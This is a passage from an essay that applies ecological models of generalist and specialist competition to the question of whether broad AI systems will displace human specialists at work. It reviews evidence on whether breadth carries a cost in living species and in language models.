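All the competitors in the tank encounter the same nutrients. But animals can often choose where to live, and a specialist that reliably finds its own habitat is much less likely to be driven out by a generalist.

In 1994, David Sloan Wilson and Jin Yoshimura modelled one generalist and two specialists in two habitats whose conditions changed from generation to generation. They concluded that all three species could easily coexist. According to Egas and colleagues, when conditions varied greatly, the species coexisted if the generalist was 40 to 99 percent as efficient as a specialist, even when up to a quarter of the animals settled at random. The generalist survives in such a model partly because it can move into whichever habitat is relatively empty at the time.

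Egas and colleagues suspected that this depended on what breadth costs. In Wilson and Yoshimura's model, a less efficient species has a smaller carrying capacity, the number of animals that a habitat can support. If $N_j$ animals live in habitat $j$, and $K_j$ is its carrying capacity for a complete specialist, each animal of species $i$ there leaves on average

$$\exp\left[r\left(1 - \frac{N_j}{e_{ij}K_j}\right)\right]$$

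descendants, where $r$ is the growth rate without crowding. Egas and colleagues compared this with a version in which inefficiency also lowers the growth rate:

$$\exp\left[r\left(e_{ij} - \frac{N_j}{K_j}\right)\right]$$

The formulas look alike but differ greatly in how they treat a specialist in the wrong habitat, where its efficiency is 0. In the first, the crowding term becomes infinite and the animal dies at once. This makes the difference between the habitats so extreme that even a specialist that judges habitats poorly always chooses the right one, where it does better than the generalist. Specialists can therefore always invade. In the second, a specialist in the wrong habitat only leaves fewer descendants. Some specialists will choose wrongly, and their losses can cancel the gains of those that chose correctly.

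How often they make it depends on their foraging accuracy, $a$. An animal enters habitat 1 with probability

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[a(f_2 - f_1)]}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ measure how well it would do in each habitat. With an accuracy of 0, it chooses at random. When inefficiency lowers both carrying capacity and growth, Egas and colleagues found many settings in which specialists cannot invade a population of generalists, roughly those with an accuracy below 1.

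It is easier to see what this means as a percentage. Suppose conditions are constant and the generalist has efficiency $e$ in both habitats. Its population grows until $N_j/K_j$ equals $e$. Specialists that choose the right habitat with probability $p$ can then increase only if

$$p\,\exp[r(1-e)] + (1-p)\exp[-re] > 1$$

Egas and colleagues set $r$ to 1.3. With that value, a generalist that is 70 percent as efficient as the specialists keeps them out unless they choose correctly at least 56 percent of the time. This threshold rises with the generalist's efficiency, reaching 83 percent when the generalist is 90 percent as efficient. An accuracy of 1 corresponds to choosing correctly about 79 percent of the time.

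Egas and colleagues asked whether a mixed community could evolve in small steps. In their model, it does so only if animals choose very accurately and conditions vary a great deal. But if a generalist arrives from elsewhere and manages to invade, all three species go on coexisting. Abrams (2006), in *Adaptive Change in the Resource-Exploitation Traits of a Generalist Consumer*, found that mixed communities evolve in small steps fairly often when the interaction between consumers and their food causes both populations to cycle. AI seems more like the generalist that arrives from elsewhere, since people did not become specialists while competing with earlier versions of AI.

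Whether generalists displace specialists also depends on the food supply. In *Population dynamics of generalist/specialist strategies in the feast-famine cycles* (2025), microbes that can use many nutrients grow more slowly, and microbes that grow fast in good times die faster in bad ones. Specialists do best until the average growth rate passes a critical value, after which generalists take over. Sparse and uncertain supplies favour specialists, although one might expect generalists to cope better with change. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* (2013) likewise finds generalists only when plenty of food flows in.

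Chance can also work against specialists. Butterworth and Rogers (2026), in *Slow evolution towards generalism in a model of variable dietary range*, simulated consumers with either a strong preference for a few foods or a weak preference for many. Although breadth had a cost, random events pushed the consumers towards broad diets over long periods. This happened partly because when more species share the same food, each has a smaller population, which is more likely to die out by chance. But breadth does not always win. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) gives an example in which a species that eats prey of every age dies out in competition with one that eats only prey within a certain age range.

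### What would have to be true of people and AI

If we apply the tank model to work, the nutrients are the money customers spend on different kinds of job, and the death rate is the cost of keeping a competitor going. For a person, that is the cost of living. For a running copy of an AI model, it is mostly the cost of chips and electricity. A specialist "invades" if one more person can earn a living in that specialty. Pay is interchangeable, like the nutrients in the tank, because money from translating buys the same food as money from bookkeeping.

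The comparison is much less exact for doing two things at once, because a microbe with abilities (1, 1) uses both nutrients at full speed simultaneously, while an AI copy cannot use the same second of chip time for both a translation and a set of accounts. If the copy divides its time equally, its abilities are (½, ½), even if it matches the best human at each job while doing it. A human specialist who is just as good at one of these jobs, and costs just as much to keep, would therefore survive.

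But the costs need not be equal. Halve the AI's death rate and the same income supports twice as many copies. Each unit of ability then earns half as much, and the human specialist again needs an ability above 2. The AI has become as dangerous as the demon without learning anything new, simply by being cheaper to run. In this case breadth matters mainly because it gives the AI the same price advantage in every job, so that a specialist who moves to another one gains nothing. (Training is different from running. The same trained weights can serve every job, so all the jobs can help to pay for them, which is closer to the microbe with two sources of food.)

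Several other features of the models would also have to carry over:

- **Work reaches whoever does it best for the price, or fails to.** In the tank, everyone competes for everything. In the habitat model, specialists survive more easily if they find the places that suit them. The equivalent for people is that customers can tell which jobs a human specialist would do better, and send those jobs to her.
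- **Specialists stay as they are.** The microbes cannot change how they divide their enzymes. People can retrain, although an AI model's owner may be able to move it to the new job faster.
- **Nothing else holds the generalist back.** There are no predators in the tank and no corners that the generalist cannot reach. McPeek (1996), in *Trade-Offs, Food Web Structure, and the Coexistence of Habitat Specialists and Generalists*, describes how predators can let specialists live beside a generalist that faces no trade-off between habitats.

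The thresholds also assume that the demon multiplies until it has used up the supply. Doubling the supply of both nutrients doubles the number of demons and leaves the specialist's threshold at 2. Similarly, doubling the demand for every kind of work would not help human specialists if AI could expand to do all of it.

Specialists could survive more easily if AI could not expand to the limit set by its food supply. The worked example has enough food for 2 demons. If a chip shortage limited them to 1, a specialist would need an ability of only 1 to replace itself. If the shortage limited them to 0.5, a specialist could survive with little more than half the demon's ability at its own job.

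## Whether breadth is costly in living species

In the tank and habitat models, the modeller chooses how large a disadvantage breadth carries, and that choice largely determines the outcome. The first premise of the argument about AI is that real specialists persist because breadth carries a disadvantage. Biologists have looked for this disadvantage by letting organisms evolve to use new foods or hosts and measuring what they lose, and by comparing existing species. They have found it less often than they expected.

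### Viruses with two hosts

A mutation that helps an organism in one environment may harm it in another, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. This is the usual reason for expecting a generalist to do less well in each environment than a specialist. A virus, for instance, has to attach to particular molecules on the cells it infects, and a change that suits a new host's cells may suit the old host's less well. *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* (Bono, Draghi and Turner, 2020) reviews the evidence and concludes that experiments have not consistently found such trade-offs. Rees Kassen, who reviewed such experiments in 2002, gave a similar account to the blog of the journal Oikos. According to its post *Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?* (2011), he finds trade-offs between environments neither as common nor as strong as biologists tend to think they ought to be.

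Bono, Gensel and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary rescue and the coexistence of generalist and specialist competitors*, studied phi-6, a virus that infects bacteria. In the laboratory it lives on one species of *Pseudomonas*, and it needs a mutation to infect a second. They added the virus to a mixture of both bacteria, one virus to every ten cells, and let it multiply for six hours, or about three generations. Then they filtered out the bacteria and moved a sample of the viruses to a fresh mixture. To count the generalists, they spread some viruses over a layer of both bacteria. A generalist kills both kinds and leaves a clear spot, whereas a specialist leaves a cloudy one.

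In an earlier experiment, the team had given 15 virus populations equal numbers of the two hosts. Generalists evolved readily, with no apparent loss of fitness on the old host, and tended to drive out the specialists within 20 transfers. This result fits the argument about AI, which implies that a generalist without trade-offs will displace specialists.

For the 2015 experiment, the team supplied nine of the old host for every one of the new. Generalists evolved again, but they spread more slowly, and the specialists survived in all six populations. The team kept three of these going for 100 transfers, about 300 generations, and both types were still there at the end. The tank model points the same way: if a specialist's food makes up nine tenths of the supply instead of half, the advantage it needs over the generalist falls from 100 percent to about 11 percent. (A flask that someone refills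 every six hours is not a tank with a steady inflow, so the exact figures don't carry over.)

The specialists also improved. After 20 transfers, Bono and colleagues grew generalists and specialists from the same population on the old host alone, and the ratio of generalists to specialists fell by 37 percent in six hours. After 100 transfers it still fell by 27 percent. To find out whether the generalists had become worse or the specialists better, the team also grew the generalists against a frozen sample of the original virus. The generalists lost to it at transfer 20, so their breadth was a disadvantage at first. By transfer 100 the average disadvantage had gone, and two of the three populations showed none. The specialists still outcompeted the generalists around them because they had become better at infecting the old host. Bono and colleagues call this evolutionary rescue. New hosts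 were scarce, so the generalists spread slowly enough for the specialists to adapt before dying out.

One virus may not be typical, but a wider survey found a similar pattern. *Quantifying the strength of viral fitness trade-offs between hosts* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2024) combines 26 studies that measured the effects of single mutations in two or more hosts. They covered 153 mutations in 20 viruses and provided 681 comparisons between pairs of hosts. Overall, mutations that helped or harmed a virus in one host tended to do the same in others. Many mutations did help in one host and harm in another, but no more often than chance would produce. About two thirds of all the measured effects were harmful, so a mutation that helps in one host will often do harm in another by chance. However, many of the effects were close to zero, where a small measurement error can make a gain look like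 a loss.

### When a cost appears

Whether an experiment finds a trade-off depends partly on where the organisms evolve. If a virus lives only on a new host, mutations that severely impair it on the old host can spread, because it never meets the old host. If it meets both, selection removes those mutations. *The emergence of performance trade-offs during local adaptation* (2016) reviewed evolution experiments and found that trade-offs were more likely to evolve in uniform environments than in varied ones. So a specialist that is bad at other things did not necessarily have to lose those abilities to become good at its specialty.

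Beetles can also broaden their diet without an apparent loss. Hausch, Fox and Vamosi (2017), in *Coevolution of competing Callosobruchus species does not stabilize coexistence*, kept two species whose larvae grow inside beans. *Callosobruchus maculatus* is the better competitor in adzuki beans, but many of its larvae die in lentils. *C. chinensis* can use both. The two species therefore appear to show an ordinary trade-off between specialist and generalist.

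Hausch and colleagues set up 20 populations of each of two beetle species, a generalist and a specialist, mixing five strains in each population so that selection had variation to work on. They raised the species, either separately or together, on equal weights of adzuki beans and lentils for up to 12 generations. The generalist became better at using lentils without adapting any less well to adzuki beans, whether or not the specialist was present. It also became better at invading specialist populations, while the specialist did not become better at invading generalist populations.

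But twelve generations is a short time, and so is 300. Li, Petrov and Sherlock, in *Single nucleotide mapping of trait space reveals Pareto fronts that constrain adaptation*, note that evolving microbes often improve in every measured trait, at least at first. They isolated thousands of yeast clones with beneficial mutations, measured how each performed in different parts of its growth cycle, and found a trade-off surface, a set of limits beyond which a gain in one trait meant a loss in another. An experiment that finds no trade-off may have stopped before its organisms reached those limits.

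### Adapting more slowly

If breadth sometimes involves no trade-off, something else must explain why generalists have not replaced specialists. Michael Whitlock proposed in 1996 that specialists can outcompete generalists by adapting faster.

A generalist has to adapt to all its foods, and selection for each one is weaker than in a specialist. Suppose a mutation raises an organism's growth by 2 percent on one food and has no effect on any other. In a specialist on that food, the mutation spreads from one individual in a million to half the population in about 690 generations. In a generalist that gets half its living from the food, carriers gain only 1 percent on average, and the same spread takes about 1,380 generations. With ten equally important foods, it takes about 6,900.

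The generalist would eventually catch up if the foods stayed the same, but a parasite's hosts keep evolving new defences. *The problem of mediocre generalists*, which discusses Whitlock's argument and a similar one by Tadeusz Kawecki, points out that a generalist could in theory match the specialist in every environment and still fall behind, because selection cannot keep it well adapted to all of them at once. Whitlock's title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

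A lineage that adapts more slowly at first can still win. In a long-running *E. coli* experiment described by Bono, Draghi and Turner, lineages that were behind after 500 generations went on to win over roughly the next 900, because the leaders had an early mutation that closed off some useful later ones. Becoming a generalist may close off later mutations in a similar way. When researchers gave the virus phi-6 yet another new host, specialists could infect it through at least nine different mutations in several genes, while viruses that had already become generalists could do so through only one or two, in a single gene.

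Simulations suggest that slow adaptation can even make a population specialize when a broader niche would suit it better. In *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs*, populations could live in a common environment and a rarer one that was just as good. Adapting to the common one interfered with adapting to the rare one, especially when individuals seldom exchanged genes. Some became trapped in a narrow niche although no trade-off kept them there.

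Bono, Draghi and Turner think that specialists survive because generalists adapt slowly, and that this explains their survival better than the idea that a generalist does each task less well. But they say that nobody has tested this directly. A generalist's larger population might make up for some of the delay. A specialist is also protected only while it adapts faster than the generalist. By the same reasoning, people would be protected only while they improved at their jobs faster than developers improved the models that compete with them.

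### Five hundred species

Many ecological models assume a trade-off between finding scarce food and eating plentiful food quickly. Species that are good at the first are called gleaners, and species that are good at the second are called exploiters. If the food supply varies, gleaners do better when food is scarce and exploiters do better when it is plentiful, so both can survive.

Kiørboe and Thomas (2020), in *Heterotrophic eukaryotes show a slow-fast continuum, not a gleaner-exploiter trade-off*, tested for a trade-off between finding food and eating it, using published feeding measurements for more than 500 species, from single cells to large mammals. They compared each species' maximum rate of searching its surroundings for food with its maximum rate of eating. Species that searched faster also tended to eat faster, the opposite of what a trade-off predicts. This was true within every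 group of organisms they examined. Large animals do more of both, but correcting for body mass weakened the relationship without reversing it.

In a University of Geneva press release, *Biodiversity hypothesis called into question* (2020), Thomas still says that diversity is very hard to maintain without trade-offs, and suggests that the real trade-off involves risk. An animal that searches more actively finds more food in good times and bad, but is also more likely to meet a predator. There is good independent evidence that fast growth makes animals more vulnerable to predators. But inferring a trade-off only from the survival of many species assumes that diversity requires trade-offs, which is the premise that needs testing.

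A species can also survive because of an advantage that a comparison of two abilities would miss. *Extending the gleaner–opportunist trade-off* (Yamamichi and Letten, 2022) describes a model in which one species needs less food to survive and also grows faster when food is plentiful, yet its rival persists. The stronger species overeats, so its food repeatedly runs out and recovers, and the rival starves more slowly when almost nothing is left. As the rival becomes common, the food supply steadies and the stronger species recovers.

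Plankton that can both photosynthesize and eat other organisms do not dominate, even though they can eat some of their competitors. Biologists usually assume that a trade-off holds them back. *Trait trade-offs in phagotrophic microalgae* looked systematically for such trade-offs and found no clear evidence of them, except perhaps in one group. *A social niche breadth score reveals niche range strategies*, which covers microbes more widely, reports that those found in many kinds of community tend to dominate locally and can double faster than specialists. The specialists persist at low but steady numbers.

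### Acquisition and allocation

The positive relationship that Kiørboe and Thomas found may hide a trade-off in how organisms allocate resources, because some acquire more than others. Well-fed animals, for example, can both breed more and live longer, even though food used for breeding can't also be used for survival. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong gave the standard explanation of this effect in 1986.

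Three hypothetical animals divide their energy between finding food and digesting it, with 40, 50 and 60 percent going to finding it. If each has 10 units of energy, they spend 4, 5 and 6 units on finding food and 6, 5 and 4 on digesting it, so the best finder is the worst digester. If they have 6, 10 and 14 units instead, they spend 2.4, 5 and 8.4 units on finding food and 3.6, 5 and 5.6 on digesting it, so the best finder is also the best digester. Each animal still has to take a unit from one task to spend it on the other.

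In general, let $A$ be the energy an animal acquires and $b$ the share it allocates to finding food. If the two vary independently and the average share is a half, the covariance between what animals spend on the two tasks is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{4} - \sigma_b^2\left(\mu_A^2 + \sigma_A^2\right)$$

where $\mu_A$ is the average energy acquired, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of $A$ and $b$. A positive result means that animals spending more on one task also tend to spend more on the other. If the shares have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the result is positive once the standard deviation of energy exceeds about 20 percent of the average. Fairly ordinary differences in acquisition are enough to hide the trade-off.

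Biologists usually take this as a warning not to give up on trade-offs too soon. But a hidden trade-off does little to help a weaker competitor survive. The animal with 14 units is better at both tasks than the animal with 10, even though it also has to divide its budget. Similarly, every species in the tank had to divide its enzymes, yet a generalist with 1 percent more enzyme drove all the others out. A weaker competitor is safer if acquiring more has its own drawbacks, for instance because active searchers get eaten. The same caution applies to AI models that are better at many tasks at once because their developers used more compute.

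### When separate worlds meet

If some lineages could keep gaining abilities at no cost, we would expect species from different continents to end up unequal. Natural land bridges and sea routes have occasionally joined regions whose species had evolved apart for millions of years. In *Diversification, biotic interchange, and the universal trade-off hypothesis* (2011), David Tilman used fossils to examine what happened after such regions were joined.

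If evolution had produced better competitors in one region, they should have wiped out their counterparts in the other. But in the fossil records of molluscs, mammals, trees and other groups, ecologically similar species from the two regions almost always coexisted for a million years or more. Tilman's universal trade-off hypothesis suggests that these species, although they evolved separately, were all bound to the same trade-off surface, and that evolution moved them along it without lifting one region's species above it. Moravec's example of the southern marsupials would be a rare exception.

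Surviving species might show a trade-off for a simpler reason, which the Oikos post borrows from the economist Nick Rowe. Suppose organisms can have any combination of two abilities, and the types are scattered at random on a graph of those abilities. Competition removes every type that is worse than another at both. The survivors lie along the upper right edge of the scatter, where a type that is better at one ability is almost always worse at the other. They show a trade-off even though nothing prevented an organism from being good at both. The trade-off would then be a result of competition rather than the reason specialists persist.

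This would explain a trade-off among the species of one continent, but not why two continents should have the same one. If the two scatters were random and separate, one continent's edge would probably lie further out than the other's, and its species would win when they met. The fossils are therefore better evidence for a shared constraint than trade-offs among neighbouring species are. This evidence is still indirect, because species may also coexist for other reasons, such as having different predators. Some biologists, including Jason Fridley and Dov Sax, have disputed the hypothesis.

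### Invaders with human help

People now carry species between continents much faster than land bridges did, and look after many of them on arrival. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (2018), by Jane Catford, Michael Bode and Tilman, examines how this might affect native plants.

Their model landscape consists of many small sites, each with room for one plant. A strong competitor can take a site from a weaker one, but the weaker one is better at colonizing new sites. With species ranked from the strongest competitor to the weakest, the proportion of sites that species $i$ holds, $p_i$, changes at the rate

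$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = (c_i p_i + h_i)\left(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{i} p_j\right) - \left(m_i + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1}(c_j p_j + h_j)\right)p_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the species' colonization rate and $m_i$ is its death rate. The first part of the equation is the gain from sites that are empty or held by weaker species, and the second is the loss from deaths and from stronger species taking over. The term $h_i$ is seed from outside, such as from gardens and pastures, and does not depend on how many of the species' plants already grow in the landscape. At an $h$ of 0.1, outside seed could colonize 10 percent of the sites in an empty plot.

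Catford, Bode and Tilman generated 500 million communities of 20 species with random colonization rates and no outside seed. In every community, better colonizers were weaker competitors, but all 20 species could coexist in only 250 communities. Even a perfect trade-off was rarely enough, because the species' colonization rates also had to be suitably spaced.

In one of the stable communities, the tenth-strongest competitor served as the invader and received outside seed, with its own abilities unchanged. A two-species example shows why this harms other species. Both species have a death rate of 0.05, and the stronger has a colonization rate of 0.1. Without outside seed, the stronger species holds half the sites, and the weaker one can survive if its colonization rate exceeds 0.2. The table gives the number of extinctions in the 20-species model, then the results for the two-species example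 when the stronger species gets outside seed.

| Outside seed, $h$ | Native species lost, of 19 | Two species: sites held by the stronger | Two species: colonization rate the weaker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.025 | 3 | 64% | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 71% | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 78% | 1.04 |

The extra seed harms the weaker species by leaving fewer sites free and by making that species lose its existing sites faster. In the 20-species community, the invader put the ten weaker competitors at risk and did not affect the nine stronger ones. Among the weaker species, those closest to the invader in colonizing ability suffered most.

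People provide this subsidy, often unintentionally. Gardeners in Florida grow Mexican petunia, and stormwater carries its seed into nearby forests, where its dense stands displace native plants. People can also help a plant by moving it away from its enemies. Catford and colleagues cite a study of 473 European plant species growing wild in the United States, where on average 84 percent fewer kinds of fungi infected them than in Europe. Monterey pine has a tiny native range in California and Mexico, where fires are frequent and disease is heavy. People have planted more than four million hectares of it around the world, and it now invades native vegetation across much of the southern hemisphere.

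These plants are unusual, because most introduced species never become dominant or displace native ones, and many cannot establish themselves outside cultivation. About 13,000 plant species now grow wild outside their native range, yet introduced species have so far caused relatively few global extinctions through competition of this kind. More may follow, because in the model extinctions take tens to hundreds of generations. If the outside seed stops in time, most native populations can eventually recover, although some may die out while their numbers are low.

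AI also spreads with human help, but only some of that help is like outside seed. A company that buys more chips because its customers pay for more work grows from its own success, much as a plant spreads from the sites it already holds. Investors who let the company sell below cost are more like the gardeners in Florida, and they can withdraw their support.

### How much of the first premise survives

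The first premise is too strong. In some generalists, breadth causes no measurable loss of performance, and specialists can survive for other reasons, such as adapting faster. A safer claim is that specialists persist when no competitor outperforms them in everything that affects survival where they live. One common reason no competitor does so is that breadth makes generalists worse at some of those things.

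This gives human specialists little reassurance. The argument about AI requires only that specialists be in danger when a competitor's breadth involves no trade-off, not that breadth involve a trade-off in every living species. The viruses with equal numbers of two hosts were an example of that danger. But the viruses with nine old hosts for every new one show that the danger also depends on what share of the available resources the specialist's niche provides, and on how much time the specialist has to improve.

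## Whether breadth costs AI systems skill

The second premise is that AI can be broad while losing little or no skill. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorems against this, and Hoel relies on a looser version of the same idea. The theorems are too narrow to rule out a good generalist, so there is still reason to test real systems.

### What the theorems prove

A searcher may open two of three closed boxes, each of which either holds a coin or is empty. There are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box the searcher opens first is empty in four of them, and the second is also empty in two of those four. Every search method therefore finds a coin in six of the eight arrangements. Choosing the second box based on what is in the first does not help, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

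Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the same thing for any finite number of boxes with any finite range of contents. In their version, a problem $f$ assigns a cost to every point in a search space, and an algorithm $a$ uses the points it has already tried to choose the next one. If $d$ is the list of costs it has found after trying $m$ different points, then for any two algorithms

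$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum covers every possible problem. Whatever an algorithm gains on some problems, it loses on the rest. An algorithm that looks for low costs by moving downhill does no better on average than one that moves uphill, or than one that searches at random. A similar theorem covers learning from examples: over all possible ways of sorting items into two classes, every learning algorithm gets half of the unseen items right on average. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this with a general-purpose classifier that does moderately well on everything and has the same total score as any other. Hoel's merely decent generalist, which loses to a specialist everywhere, fits that picture.

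The no-free-lunch result applies to an average over every possible problem. Suppose that only two arrangements of the three boxes ever occur, both with coins in exactly two neighbouring boxes. A searcher who opens the middle box first then finds a coin every time. Over all eight arrangements, opening the middle box first would be no better than opening either of the others first. Wolpert and Macready accept that nobody in practice faces all problems with equal probability. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that the uniform average is a tool for proving things, not a belief about the world. How well an algorithm does depends on how closely it matches the problems that actually come up.

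Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are very unlike a random sample of possible ones. They measure structure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. For a random string of bits, the chance that some program is at least $k$ bits shorter than the string is no more than $2^{1-k}$, so the chance of saving 100 bits is less than one in $10^{29}$. Real datasets, by contrast, compress easily, and they also seem to share some of their structure. When Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into small images, networks designed for photographs could learn from them.

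A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well at tasks that look unrelated. By the standard of the theorems, it is a specialist in problems that have structure. It gives up skill at predicting noise, which has no practical value.

Wolpert fairly objects that arguments of this kind assume a particular distribution of problems without proving it. Even if problems do have structure, a given algorithm may not exploit it. Still, the no-free-lunch theorems leave open whether a generalist or a specialist does better at the tasks people pay for, and only measurement can settle that.

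The theorems also don't rule out an advantage for a competitor with more resources, because they compare algorithms that have tried the same number of points. A searcher who may open all three boxes finds a coin in seven arrangements instead of six, and never does worse than one who may open only two. In the ecologists' terms, the theorems cover allocation but not acquisition.

### Models of the same size

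A study can compare general and specialist AI models of equal size, models of equal cost, or the best model of each kind regardless of size or cost. A specialist can easily win one of these comparisons and lose another, so a study's result can depend on which comparison it made.

Comparing models of equal size, meaning the same number of weights (usually called parameters), comes closest to testing for a trade-off. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) provides the cleanest test, using relation extraction. In this task, a model reads a sentence in which two names are marked and chooses the relation between them from a fixed list, for example that a person was born in a place. Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned copies of five small models, with between 360 million and 3 billion parameters, on general text such as news and encyclopedia articles, on biographies and fiction,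 or on an equal mixture of the two. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of true relations a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and has a maximum of 1.

The mixed models scored about 0.02 less than the specialists in each field. If one leaves out two runs that produced mostly unusable answers, the specialist won 13 of the 17 direct comparisons. Part of its lead may come from practice. No model trained on more than 200,000 examples, so a mixed model could see at most 100,000 from each field. If lack of room were the problem, the smallest model should have suffered most from the mixture, yet it did better with it in three comparisons out of four. (Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version only once, so some of these small differences may be luck.)

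Narrower training sometimes makes a model worse at medical tasks. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared a general Llama model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. They tested whether each model could pick the right definition of a medical term from five options, and whether it could tell if a term in a patient's record was jargon. The general model did better on both tests, although the gap on definitions was small enough to be due to chance. On the jargon test, 367 of the 368 cases that only the medical model got wrong were ordinary terms that it classed as jargon.

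In a harder test, *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) gave models the title of a meta-analysis, a paper that pools the results of earlier studies, and asked for its conclusion. Three AI judges marked the answers out of 5. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's general model Gemma, clearly outscored Gemma when both worked from memory, but its lead nearly vanished when both could read the abstracts of the underlying studies. Much of what the medical training added was apparently knowledge that a general model can look up.

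Specialization helped more in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), which trained general models further on 7.3 million German medical web pages. The models then answered German medical questions better, but they also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares two small models that sort reports of terrorist attacks by type. Before being trained on the task, one model, ConfliBERT, was trained on texts about armed conflict and the other on a general collection of text. ConfliBERT was almost four points more accurate overall, but the two were nearly equal on bombings and kidnappings. Meher attributes most of the gap to the three rarest types of attack. These make up less than 2 percent of the cases, so missing them cannot by itself explain a gap of almost four points.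 The general model must also have raised false alarms or done worse on some of the more common types.

| Task | Parameters | Broader model | Narrower model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in general text | 0.36 to 3 billion | 0.753 | 0.772 |
| Relations in literary text | 0.36 to 3 billion | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| Defining medical terms | 8 billion | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Recognizing medical jargon | 8 billion | 58.8% | 53.1% |
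| Medical conclusions from memory | 27 billion | 1.77 of 5 | 2.17 of 5 |
| Medical conclusions with abstracts | 27 billion | 2.58 of 5 | 2.72 of 5 |
| German medical questions | 7 billion | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| German medical questions | 24 billion | 71.9% | 74.9% |
| Types of terrorist attack | under 1 billion | 75.5% | 79.3% |

The narrower model is ahead in seven of the nine rows, usually by a few points. But in the medical pairs, the narrower model is a general model with extra training. Its lead shows that more training in a subject helps, but doesn't show that knowing other subjects hurts. The relation-extraction test is the only one in which both models had the same amount of training.

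### Models of the same cost

The number of parameters in a model matters to a hospital or a publisher only because, among models of similar design, larger ones generally cost more to run.

In the German results, the specialized 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.3 percent, and the general 24-billion-parameter model, with no dedicated medical training, scored 71.9 percent. The specialist nearly matched the general model on anatomy and clinical knowledge, but scored only 54.2 percent against 68.8 on translated questions from a medical exam. Whether the higher scores justify choosing a model three times the size depends on the job. Doll and colleagues note that data protection rules push German hospitals towards models they can run on their own machines, which favours small models regardless of their scores.

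In the test by Ha and colleagues, however, the general model was the cheaper one. It was a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, and it scored 2.27 from memory, slightly above the medical model MedGemma, which has 27 billion. Both scored 2.72 when given the abstracts.

Relation extraction is the best case for a cheap specialist. Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned a model with fewer than a billion parameters in about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the model runs on the same card. But the labelled examples already existed, and for most jobs someone would have to produce them. If preparing a specialist costs $2,000 and each request then costs a tenth of a cent less than with a general model, the specialist pays for itself after two million requests. A company that sorts millions of documents will handle that many requests, but a small law firm with an unusual question won't, so a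 general model has the advantage in all the jobs that come up too seldom to justify a specialist.

Specialists also go out of date. Meher points out that BERT, the 2018 general model that ConfliBERT improved on, was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The general model in Meher's comparison, released in late 2024, was trained on 2 trillion. That is about six hundred times as much text, and it inevitably included a good deal about armed conflict. The builders of a specialist have to repeat their work from time to time to keep their lead.

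### The best system available

Small specialists can also beat the largest models. Christou and Tsoumakas ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their relation-extraction tests. On SemEval, a standard set of sentences with nine kinds of relation, the best small models scored 0.88 by the official measure and the two large ones scored about 0.70. Across seven sets of general text, a specialist with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.844 and one with half a billion averaged 0.828. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.662.

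The large models were at a disadvantage. They received the list of permitted labels but no examples of how to use them, and they ran at their default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no extended reasoning. An answer counted only if it matched the official label exactly. The small models had trained on as many as 200,000 labelled cases, so they had learned the labellers' habits as well as the task. Their largest lead was on a collection of fiction labelled by another AI model, GPT-4o. On biographies labelled by people, the lead was smaller, 0.92 against 0.83. A frontier model given the labellers' instructions, or a few hundred of their decisions, might well close much of the gap, but Christou and Tsoumakas did not test this. Their result is good evidence that a specialist can master one organization's conventions better than a newcomer can, but weaker evidence about which model understands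 the sentences better.

In the medical test by Ha and colleagues, a general model, Gemini Flash 2.5, got the best score, 3.17. Even from memory, it scored 2.90, more than the specialist MedGemma scored when given the abstracts. The test may favour Gemini a little, since Ha and colleagues used it to select the papers and a larger Gemini model was one of the three judges.

Broad models also do the longest and most demanding work people give AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a programming test in which models work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. In July 2026 the best model scored 56 percent. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is an example from mathematics. Such long projects require planning, reading, calculation and checking, so a system that was good at only one of these would make little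 progress.

Purpose-built systems excel at some tasks. Chess programs are the familiar example, and *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) adds AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather and beat traditional numerical forecasts. The paper does not compare either system with a general AI model, but both tasks have huge archives of measurements, a clear right answer and little need for language, which gives a system designed around the data an obvious advantage. A general model can still be useful in these fields without beating such programs, because it can run them as tools, as a meteorologist does.

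### Scores that rise together

The AI models that are best at mathematics tend to do well at programming and science too, whereas one might expect them to be mediocre in those fields if breadth reduced skill. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, the research organization Epoch AI compared scores on 15 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. The typical correlation between the rankings on two tests was 0.79 within one field, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between different fields.

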